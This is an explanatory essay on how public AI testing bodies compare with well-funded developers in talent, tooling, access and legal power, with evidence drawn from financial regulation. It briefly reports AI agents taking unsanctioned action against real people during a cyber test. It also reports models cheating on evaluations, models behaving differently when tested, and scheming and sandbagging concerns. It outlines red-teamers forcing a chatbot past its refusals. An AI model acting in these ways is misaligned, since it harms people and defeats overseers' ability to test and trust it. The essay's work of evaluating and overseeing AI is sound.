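# When AI developers can outspend the public bodies that test them

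## Public AI evaluators and the resources they need

A public AI evaluator is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or for weaknesses in the safeguards that should stop users from drawing on those abilities. The UK, the United States and the European Union each run one, and several other countries have set up similar institutes. Private developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the models and also test them. These companies hire from the same small pool of specialists as governments do, and they have far more money.

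Whether a public body can check the product of a much richer company is an old question in banking and medicine. The answer depends a good deal on the resources the checking requires. An AI evaluator needs talent, meaning people who can design a test and interpret what a model does in it. It also needs test data, which includes the questions, tasks and simulated targets given to the model, and tooling, which includes the software, computing power and simulators that run the tests. None of these is useful without access, which is whatever the developer lets the evaluator see and use, from an unreleased model to internal records and conversations with staff.

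### One evaluation from start to finish

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government organisation outside the United States given access for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after the announcement.

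So the work began when Anthropic provided access. At this stage, a developer often offers a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that may still change. AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview after its first report and tested that too. The testers send tasks to the model and collect its responses, but they do not learn how the developer trained it.

Next, evaluators have to decide what they want to know. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out steps that the Network's ten members, including the UK, US and EU, have agreed on. It defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. It recommends that evaluators first write down why they are testing, then define the ability in question precisely, and only then pick tests, with an argument for why a good score would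 mean something outside the test. The Network wrote this guidance for tests that software can score. AISI's cyber tests involve agents, which are models that take many steps on their own, using tools. The paper leaves agents largely to other guides but notes that many of the same practices apply.

Designing cyber tests takes people who know which parts of a real attack are hard. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI describes two sorts of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a weakness in a target system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the model must chain many such steps together. AISI built one range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. A second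 range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment.

These challenges and ranges are the test data, and they become less useful over time. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models all score near the top, because it no longer distinguishes between them. A test's questions can also leak into a model's training data, and the model may then score higher than it would on new questions. The Network therefore advises evaluators to consider keeping questions or answers private. A collection that developers cannot train on is called a private test set. AISI has been replacing its cyber tests since 2023, moving from chat questions to capture-the-flag challenges and then to ranges.

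A model's score also depends on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do by rewording instructions, changing settings, adding tools or allowing more attempts. As a starting point, the Network suggests splitting the tasks into separate sets: two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. The Network calls tuning on the same tasks that produce the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. This split leaves perhaps twenty-five of every hundred carefully written tasks to produce the published score.

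Testing also takes computing power. Developers and testers measure a model's work in tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. AISI gave Mythos Preview an average of five attempts at its harder capture-the-flag challenges, with up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. It gave the model ten attempts at the range The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion in total. Testers need to repeat tasks because the same model can fail a task and then succeed at it.

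Evaluation runs require a good deal of engineering, which *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides into five layers. One presents the tasks and scores the answers. Another isolates the model so that code it writes cannot do damage elsewhere. A third manages calls to developers' models and monitors their cost, a fourth supplies researchers with machines and data, and the last provides supercomputer capacity for hosting the largest models that developers have published for download. Isolation can fail, though. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since changed the security of its test environment.

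When the runs end, people read the transcripts. A high score may come from a loophole, such as a solution file left in the test environment. A low score may come from a misread instruction, a refusal, or a provider that serves a degraded version of the model. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Software can scan the transcripts for these problems, but the Network wants humans to check a sample of what the scanner flags, so the evaluator needs skilled people for this stage too.

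AISI then wrote up the results. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps; the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI warns against reading much into that, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial ones. AISI's ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether the model could attack a well-defended network. It expects that the scores would have been better with a budget above 100 million tokens. Reporting caveats like these is part of an evaluator's work. Canada's innovation department, ISED, asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?*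 to publish enough for readers to understand the results and use them responsibly.

AISI tests safeguards by trying to get around them. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI reports such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault.

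### Outspending and outbidding

A developer outspends an evaluator when it spends more on some resource, and outbids the evaluator when it pays more for something scarce, leaving the evaluator without it. The two have quite different consequences, though people often confuse them.

If AISI and a developer both want to hire the same security engineer and the developer makes the better offer, AISI has one fewer person to build ranges and read transcripts. The loss is the same whether the developer pays a little more or ten times more.

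AISI runs many of its evaluations with Inspect, software it released for free in 2024. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has built its own testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, replaced its in-house software with Inspect after a three-month trial, citing features that would have taken it months to build. Other governments also use Inspect. The software would work just as well even if a developer spent a hundred times as much as AISI on testing software.

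The remaining resources fall between the engineer and the software. Chips are scarce, so a richer buyer can take computing power away from a poorer one, but a government can also set some aside. AISI, for example, has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in British public programmes. A private test set loses its value when it is exposed. A developer can't use its wealth to expose the test set, but it can hire away the experts who write the questions. Only the developer can supply access to an unreleased model, and it can grant that access for free or refuse it at any price. Doubling an evaluator's budget would therefore not help unless the evaluator also had legal backing.

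### What each body can ask for and what it can demand

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release. It publishes some of its research and shares much of the rest only with government agencies and companies. It has no regulatory power. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) both call the arrangement voluntary. The latter describes giving the British and American evaluators access at various stages of a model's development.

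Developers can withhold access that they provide voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The Financial Times, as cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, said that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. A year earlier, a member of the House of Lords had asked whether AISI would acquire binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

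The American evaluator is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. It also assesses foreign models, sometimes without needing anyone's permission. For example, it could test GLM-5.2 because the Chinese company Z.ai published the model for anyone to download in June 2026.

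An executive order of June 2026 provides for the US government to preview models above a classified threshold before anyone else. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this preview as voluntary too.

US government bodies other than CAISSI do have the power to compel AI developers. In June 2026 the government blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department removed the restrictions on 30 June, a reversal that Chatham House criticised in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order followed a report by researchers at another company, Amazon, who had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

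CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration planned in October to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information.

The European Commission's AI Office is the only one of the three that can compel developers to cooperate. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026, developers have had to comply with its requests for information and, where necessary, for access to a model, or risk fines.

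### Budgets and headcounts

The published figures for the three bodies cover different things, and some of the most useful figures are missing. The latest British sum comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The AI Office's staff numbers come from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

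| Body | Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million | Funding per financial year | June 2026 | AISI |
| AISI | £360 million | Government backing, period not stated | May 2026 | The New York Times |
| AISI | £120 million | Additional investment, period not stated | October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| AISI | Roughly 100 | Employees | May 2026 | The New York Times |
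| AISI | Over 100 | Technical staff only | October 2026 | AISI |
| CAISSI | $10 million | Allocation per year | November 2026 | ABC News |
| AI Office | Over 140 | All staff | Mid-2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| AI Office | Over 40 | Staff of the AI safety unit | Mid-2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| AI Office | 71 | Staff of two units, one for regulation and compliance, one for the risks of the most advanced models | About 1 August 2026 | Politis |

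The £360 million and the £120 million add up to £480 million, which is not a yearly budget. At £66 million a year, the first sum would last about five and a half years and the second just under two. The £66 million is the figure to compare with CAISSI's $10 million, and ABC News puts the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British one.

The two counts of AISI's staff are closer than they look. The institute's own number covers only technical staff and leaves out its policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total staff must be larger. The figure of "roughly 100 employees" is probably an undercount or a loose description of the technical staff. CAISI has no comparable headcount, only ABC News' description of it as a "tiny" division. The table gives no budget for the AI Office because neither account of its staffing includes one. The office expects to add about 40 posts in the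 two units during 2027.

The developers have far more money than these public bodies. Amazon alone has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, The Irish Times reported in June 2026. That is 1,300 times CAISSI's yearly allocation, though it is one investor's contribution and not Anthropic's annual spending. A smaller but perhaps more telling figure is the value of the AI model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic will give to a separate British biosecurity laboratory. The Treasury announced in October that these would be worth up to £200 million, about three times what AISI receives in a year. The credits probably cost the two companies less than their face value.

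Neither number measures what a developer spends on evaluation. Most of a developer's money goes on things an evaluator doesn't have to buy, above all the computing power to train new models and serve paying customers. The relevant figure would be the staff time, test-writing and computing that a developer puts into looking for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, which might not change even if the company's total spending doubled. The public totals also include work other than evaluation, though on a smaller scale. AISI's funding covers research into new safeguards and more than £15 million in grants, as well as testing, and the AI Office's 140 staff also work on copyright policies and the labelling of deepfakes.

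## The argument that a poorer evaluator must fail

The gap between these budgets suggests an argument that public testing cannot work:

1. Developers can pay more than a public evaluator for talent, test data and tooling.
2. These resources are scarce, so whatever a developer buys, the public evaluator loses.
3. The quality of public testing depends on them.
4. Nothing else can take their place.

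Therefore public testing will be worse than the developers' own, and public evaluators cannot use it to check what developers report.

Developers could outbid AISI for almost any engineer. But someone who wants to work for the public will accept less pay to do so, and a developer may have to offer that person a good deal extra. The best evidence would be records of job offers showing who turned down a public post, at what salary, and where they went instead.

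Scarcity is a more doubtful premise. It holds for engineers but not for shared software such as Inspect. Even the supply of engineers can grow, because high pay at developers draws people into the field, and some of them may later work for a government. A developer's hire can therefore leave the evaluator short of staff this year but not over five years. Researchers could settle the matter by tracking how long public posts stay empty as developers hire more, and how many new specialists enter the field.

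More resources make for better tests, at least up to a point. However, a public evaluator only needs a test good enough to support a decision, which may fall well short of the best possible test. If a test using £100,000 of computing power shows that a model can take over a corporate network, spending another £900,000 adds little, but if the test finds nothing, the extra money could matter a great deal. To find out how much, several teams could test the same model on different budgets and see at what point the conclusions stop changing.

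Legal power is the obvious substitute for money. A body that can order a developer to run a test does not have to buy the computing power for it. We can judge whether this is enough by looking at whether poorly funded regulators with strong legal powers have caught faults that richer firms missed or hid.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. An auditor can catch false accounts without being able to run the company, and an evaluator may likewise be able to check testing it could not have done itself.

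The argument also reduces every failure to a shortage of resources, but a bigger budget directly helps only when the evaluator lacks the people or equipment to find a danger (lack of capacity). An evaluator may also miss a danger because the developer has information the evaluator lacks (information asymmetry) or because the evaluator prefers not to find it (capture).

### Information asymmetry

In 1986 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out what a regulator should do when a firm knows more than it does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), which explains his economics Nobel that year, gives a simple version. A government buys something from a single firm. The manager knows how efficient the firm is and how hard they are working to cut costs. The government sees only the final cost, which may be low for either reason. It knows what types of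 firm it might be facing, but not which type it has. The manager can refuse a bad deal, and each pound of public spending costs society more than a pound because taxes distort the economy.

If the government pays a fixed price, the manager keeps every saving and has good reason to work hard. But the price must be high enough for an inefficient firm to accept, so an efficient firm earns extra profit, which economists call an information rent. If the government reimburses all costs, the firm earns no rent but has no reason to save money. Laffont and Tirole proved that the best policy is to offer a menu of contracts. The firm announces the cost it expects, and the announcement determines a lump sum and the share of any overrun that the government will cover. The most efficient firm chooses a fixed price. Other firms choose to share costs with the government, and their managers work less hard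 than would be ideal. Every firm except the least efficient still earns some rent.

This regulator is talented enough to design the best possible contract, but its ignorance still leads to rents or wasted effort.

Evaluators don't buy models from developers, so the contracts don't carry over to AI, but evaluators face the same problem. A developer knows things about its model that outsiders don't, including how hard it looked for dangers. An evaluator that receives a report listing no dangers can't tell whether the model is safe or the developer didn't look hard enough.

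When a regulator deals with a firm repeatedly and cannot commit itself to future terms, a firm that reveals its low costs now will get a worse deal next time. Laffont and Tirole proved in 1988 that, under these conditions, no first-round contract can get every type of firm to reveal its costs. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a worrying test result might reason similarly. But a regulator can reduce its uncertainty about a firm by comparing it with similar firms, and a body that tests several developers' models can make such comparisons.

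The asymmetry is large in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks and how well their countermeasures work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot find out for themselves which models a company uses internally, or what those models can do. Regulators may need that information to establish that they have authority over the company.

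Disclosure would solve part of this. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) contrasts advanced AI with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps the method secret. If the maker disclosed it, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it. Recent AI models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would not fix that. In such a case, the developer may know hardly more than the evaluator and so have little to disclose.

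### Lack of capacity

An evaluator with excellent access may still lack people who can use it. The usual explanation is that private firms are richer, but *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) derives the same outcome without that assumption.

In the model, workers choose between banks and financial regulators. Some workers are more skilled than others, by the same ratio in both jobs. Banks compete for staff, so they pay each worker what that worker brings in. Regulators have a fixed budget and try to complete as many successful investigations as they can with it. Working as a regulator also has a benefit besides pay, such as a sense of public service or useful training, which is worth the same to everyone. Bankers can gain by misbehaving, but in the main case they expect this gain to be worth less than the non-pay benefit of working as a regulator.

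In Bond and Glode's example, skilled workers are twice as productive as less skilled ones, and banks pay them 200 and 100 respectively. If the attraction of regulatory work is worth 50 to either group, the regulator can hire them for 150 and 50. It therefore pays three times as much for someone who is only twice as productive. With a budget of 300, it could hire two skilled workers or six less skilled ones, and the six would complete 50% more investigations. So it hires skilled workers only when no more less skilled ones are available.

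This sorting happens even when regulators' budgets are large compared with bank profits, so the banks' wealth does not cause it. A bigger budget buys more supervision, but the regulator's staff remain less skilled, on average, than bankers. But when banking becomes more profitable or the regulator's budget shrinks, the regulator loses its most skilled people first and misbehaviour rises.

It isn't clear that AI evaluation works this way. Six ordinary testers may be unable to design an attack that two excellent ones could, and Bond and Glode acknowledge that their result requires that workers of different skill can replace one another to some extent. The assumption that the public job is more attractive by 50 is also doubtful, because someone who wants to make AI safer may find just as much purpose on a developer's safety team. If both jobs are equally attractive, the theory does not predict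 who works where. If the developer's job is more attractive by 50, the public evaluator has to pay 250 for a skilled worker and 150 for an ordinary one. Skilled workers then cost less than twice as much as ordinary ones, so the evaluator does best to hire a few excellent people.

### Capture

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines capture broadly, to include any influence of special interests on what the state does. Laffont and Tirole's 1991 theory covers a narrower case, a deal to hide information. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account, a higher authority, such as a parliament, relies on an agency to regulate a firm. The agency sometimes obtains hard evidence of the firm's costs. If they are high, the firm is happy for everyone to know. If they are low, the firm would lose its information rent if the agency disclosed them, so it will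 pay the agency anything up to that amount to stay silent. The payment could be a well-paid job, although Liberty Street Economics (2015), a New York Fed blog, found that staff movements in US banking regulation did not fit the idea of jobs as payment.

The theory assumes that the agency is self-interested and can suppress what it finds. It does not assume incompetence or ignorance, since the agency knows the truth and hides it. Hiring more examiners would not make the firm's offer less tempting. The higher authority can instead reward the agency for disclosure, or choose contracts that leave the firm a smaller rent to protect.

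*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares AI evaluators that depend on revenue from the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies that issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Taxpayers fund public evaluators, but an evaluator that relies on voluntary access still depends on developers, and it may hesitate to publish a finding that could lose it access to the next model. A lack of expertise increases this dependence, because officials who recognize it turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

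### Two imagined evaluators

A public evaluator with ten times a developer's testing budget, but only an ordinary customer's access, would never lose an engineer to a better offer. It could study a downloadable model such as GLM-5.2 in depth. Once a commercial model was on sale, it could attack the safeguards for as long as it liked and would probably find flaws. But it would learn nothing about the models the developer keeps for internal use. It could test commercial models only with their safeguards on, so if a model refused to discuss a weapon, the evaluator would have to break the safeguards to find out what the model knew. It also couldn't inform the decision to release a model, because it would get access only after the developer had made that decision.

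A developer might need approval before release from an evaluator with forty staff and a modest budget. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval rules counteract information asymmetry, because a firm has to share safety information to make the case for its product. Drug regulators have long worked this way. The evaluator's staff can read the developer's case, look for gaps, and refuse approval until the developer fills them.

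A small team can find many flaws in a developer's safety argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little help from DeepMind. DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm, since ordinary oversight stops everyone else. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They also noted that DeepMind had not defined severe harm, or shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming in its tests. The reviewers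 had no power to make DeepMind respond, whereas an approval body would.

The small evaluator, however, sees mostly the evidence that the developer chose to produce, and it needs at least a few people who can tell what is missing. Its approval would also be worth a lot of money, so by Laffont and Tirole's reasoning, developers would have more reason to capture it than to capture a body that can only write reports. Still, it has a much better chance than the rich evaluator of stopping a dangerous release.

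### Finding a flaw and showing there is none

An evaluator needs only one prompt that gets past a safeguard to show that it can fail. AISI's team got past OpenAI's safeguards within hours, which showed that they could fail however much OpenAI had spent on them.

To show that no prompt can get a dangerous answer from a model, an evaluator would have to rule out every wording, tool and sequence of steps. If a model answers one request in a thousand dangerously, an evaluator who sends 3,000 random requests has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. So 3,000 clean answers are fairly good evidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. To get the same assurance that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator needs three million clean answers. Even that would be little evidence of how the model holds up against attackers, who search for a request that works rather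 than sending random ones.

Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar limit. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating their results as lower bounds on a model's abilities, since better elicitation might reveal more. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful ability. AISI, quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A developer with a hundred times AISI's budget can search longer for harmful abilities, but it can't search exhaustively either.

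Showing that a model is dangerous can also be expensive, because a model that does well on biology questions cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the researcher Righetti, who considers failure on such a test more informative than success, because a model that fails is probably safe in that respect. But failure is only good evidence of safety if the testers got the model to do its best.

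Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, which would leave the poorer side paying for the long search. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as firms do in other high-risk industries, though they concede that developers cannot yet show how their models reach conclusions. The evaluator's main job would then be to find a flaw in the developer's case.

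For some claims, mathematicians can say exactly how much less work it takes to check a claim than to prove it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explains that in an interactive proof, a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power questions a stronger prover that it does not trust, and can solve many more kinds of problem than it could alone. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, apply the idea to claims about a model's average behaviour.

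Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 80% of a class of harmful requests, and the evaluator wants to catch an exaggeration of one percentage point. Measuring the rate that finely takes around 10,000 scored answers. The developer runs all 10,000 requests, scores the answers and reports each result, and the evaluator checks that the results average 80%. If the true figure is 79%, the developer must have misreported about one answer in a hundred. The evaluator then has about a 95% chance of finding a false report by rerunning 300 requests chosen at random. In general, if *g* is the size of the error to catch, the developer's work grows in proportion to 1/*g*², while the evaluator's grows only in proportion to 1/*g*.

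The saving depends on the developer not changing the model after learning which requests the evaluator will use, and on the two sides scoring answers in nearly the same way. Claims about rare groups of users cost more to check. If the requests have to come from real users, the evaluator must still collect all 10,000 itself, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the developer can reduce that number by much. Generating artificial requests with a public program avoids this expense, but the result then applies to real users only if the artificial requests resemble theirs. Because the method checks an average, it also cannot establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer could honestly report 10,000 answers that all came from a weak attempt to elicit it.

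## Pay and the revolving door in financial regulation

*Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares American pay in finance with pay in the rest of the private sector from 1909 to 2006. Until 1933, finance workers earned over 50% more on average. The premium shrank after the mid-1930s and had almost vanished by 1980, but by 2006 it had reached 70%. Finance firms employ more educated people, but that explains only part of the gap. Finance workers earned no more than similarly educated workers in 1990 and about 50% more in 2006.

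Regulators' pay did not keep up with pay in finance. Philippon and Reshef compared top finance executives with the best-paid regulators who were not political appointees. The executives earned 10 times as much in 1980 and over 60 times as much in 2005, or 40 times as much without bonuses. They conclude that regulatory agencies could not have attracted and kept highly skilled finance workers, and offer this as a possible explanation for regulatory failures. They base this conclusion on pay and did not measure how skilled the regulators were or how well they did their jobs.

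The ratio also overstates what most examiners give up, since few of them could become bank chief executives. Finance workers also bear more risk than they used to, because their pay varies more and a larger share of it comes late in their careers. Philippon and Reshef estimate that a cautious worker with no savings would value the 50% premium at 20–30%. An agency that offers a steady salary therefore has a smaller gap to close than the difference in average pay.

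Regulation seems to affect the gap. Skilled people left finance after the US government tightened its rules in the 1930s, and they returned as it loosened them in the 1980s and 1990s. Philippon and Reshef think tight rules leave skilled workers less room to be creative. If so, light regulation makes the industry richer, which makes it harder for the regulator to hire.

### Leaving the civil service pay scale

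The US government pays most of its office staff on the General Schedule, a scale of fixed grades that takes little account of what a lawyer or economist could earn on Wall Street. In 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations had failed, Congress let the federal banking regulators set their own staff pay but told them to keep it comparable across agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets, stayed on the old scale. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In January 2002, the Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act gave the SEC much the same freedom over pay as the banking regulators.

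Philippon and Reshef's ratio doesn't reflect this change, because they use the government's general pay scale for senior officials as a proxy for top regulators' pay. But even if an agency paid its top people 25% above that scale, finance executives would earn 48 times as much as them, rather than 60 times. A raise of that size could matter a good deal to the official who gets it, but it would leave nearly all of the gap in place.

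It is harder to establish whether such freedom helps agencies keep people. The best career records come from banking. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 CVs of people who had worked for a federal or state banking regulator from a professional networking website. They estimate that about 88% of those who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. The median stay was six years, and people with a postgraduate degree stayed about two years less than others.

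The federal agencies in this sample could set their own pay for almost the whole period, but they still kept a smaller share of their recruits as time went on. They might have kept even fewer on the ordinary federal pay scale. People who had never worked for a regulator also changed jobs more often over time, so some of the decline may have been unrelated to regulators' pay.

Lucca and colleagues found that regulators left for private jobs more often in good times than around recessions. The SEC got its pay law just after the dot-com bubble burst, so the slump could explain any fall in departures over the following years as easily as the raise could. In Bond and Glode's model, a banking boom draws away the most skilled regulators first, but Lucca and colleagues found that departures of more and less educated staff followed the economy to about the same degree.

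An agency that pays well can still lose staff when its own government wants to cut jobs. In early 2025 the SEC offered employees $50,000 to resign or retire, as part of the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal workforce. In May its chairman, Paul Atkins, told a House subcommittee that the staff had fallen from about 5,000 to about 4,200 since the start of the fiscal year.

### Two accounts of the revolving door

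When regulators do leave, many go to the firms they oversaw or to the law firms that defend those firms. Critics worry less about losing these staff than about their conduct before they go, because an official who hopes for a job at a bank may not want to offend it. Sheila Bair, who ran the agency that insures US bank deposits during the 2008 crisis, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated, according to PBS.

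The rival account is that banks and law firms want people who know the rules and are good at their work, which gives officials who hope to leave a reason to master the subject and be seen winning difficult cases. Economists call this the human capital hypothesis, and the critics' version rent seeking or quid pro quo.

If firms reward favours, the officials who leave are likely to have been lenient in office, whereas if firms reward skill, they are likely to have been strict or accurate. Lucca and colleagues add a less flattering version of the skill account, which they call regulatory schooling. Officials may favour complicated rules because only people who have worked for the regulator will understand them, which makes those people more valuable to banks. Such officials would be strict, but they would burden the public with needlessly complex rules.

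### Lawyers, bank regulators and the firms that hire them

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, tested the two accounts on SEC lawyers who took companies to court for misstating their accounts. They followed 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. Their manuscript, deHaan, Koh and colleagues' *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), reports that 58% were still at the SEC when data collection ended in July 2011. Another 31% had joined private law firms, and the rest had gone elsewhere.

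The researchers judged how tough a lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They did not count victories, because 93% of cases settled, and a settlement can follow from either a tough or a lax approach.

Lawyers who later joined law firms had obtained larger damages than their colleagues in cases where there were any, but did not differ on the other measures. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, who had been tougher on average. One additional case in the sample defended by a lawyer's future employer was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

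On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when the SEC lawyers worked in Washington, near the agency's senior officials, and when the defence firm employed more former SEC lawyers. These results fit the critics' account, because personal connections probably matter most in those cases.

The study also covers cases only after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could help it more by dropping an investigation early, and the SEC doesn't release the names of those it investigated but never charged. deHaan and colleagues tested for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC is less free to drop. In those cases, a lenient lawyer would have to show leniency in the choice of charges. They found no sign of this, but the test provides little evidence about obscure cases.

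Lucca and colleagues compared bank regulators' departures with the number of severe public orders, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice, that each agency issued in each state and year. When enforcement was stricter, more regulators left for the private sector, and the number of people joining the agencies rose by even more. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left, so Lucca and colleagues read the result as evidence against the trade and for regulatory schooling, though they call the test "admittedly naïve". The test does not link individual officials to the treatment of individual banks. Banks under orders also need staff who understand the orders, and might hire more former regulators even if some of them had been lenient.

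Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied the firms that hire former regulators. Their sample covers 2001 to 2015 and, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, includes 994 listed financial firms, 31% of which had a board member or senior executive with experience at a regulator. When a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by 0.6% on average relative to the industry. Investors might have valued the hire's expertise or their connections at the agency, and the price rise alone doesn't show which.

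In the quarter after a firm hired an executive from an agency that regulated it, the firm-specific part of its share-price swings fell by about 7.5% of its average level. The firms also reduced their borrowing relative to their size. Shive and Forster found no such change when a firm hired an executive without regulatory experience, or one from an agency that did not regulate it. They think that firms hire former regulators when they see a need to reduce risk, perhaps because the regulator has asked them to. In that case, the hire may be more a sign of the firm's decision to reduce risk than the cause of it.

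Shive and Forster also checked whether regulators favoured firms that hired their officials. They found little evidence of fewer regulatory actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. Because much of bank supervision is confidential, they could study only public actions. They therefore conclude only that if officials are trading favours for jobs, they are not doing it flagrantly.

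Regulators also hire people from industry. deHaan and colleagues used career histories to study a smaller group of SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms, and found no systematic difference in their results. But McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research in which regulators favoured their former employers, though less so as time passed. An agency that hires from industry for expertise may therefore want to keep recruits off work involving their old firms for a while.

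*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on the SEC's revolving door as inconclusive. A basic difficulty is that nobody knows the correct penalty in a fraud case, so researchers can't tell whether a lawyer who wins large damages is diligent or merely harsh. To find out whether ambitious evaluators are better, they need a setting where later events show who was right.

### Analysts who rate their future employers

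A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and it later becomes clear which grades were wrong. The agencies are private companies, but their ratings affect the public because banking rules use them to determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses.

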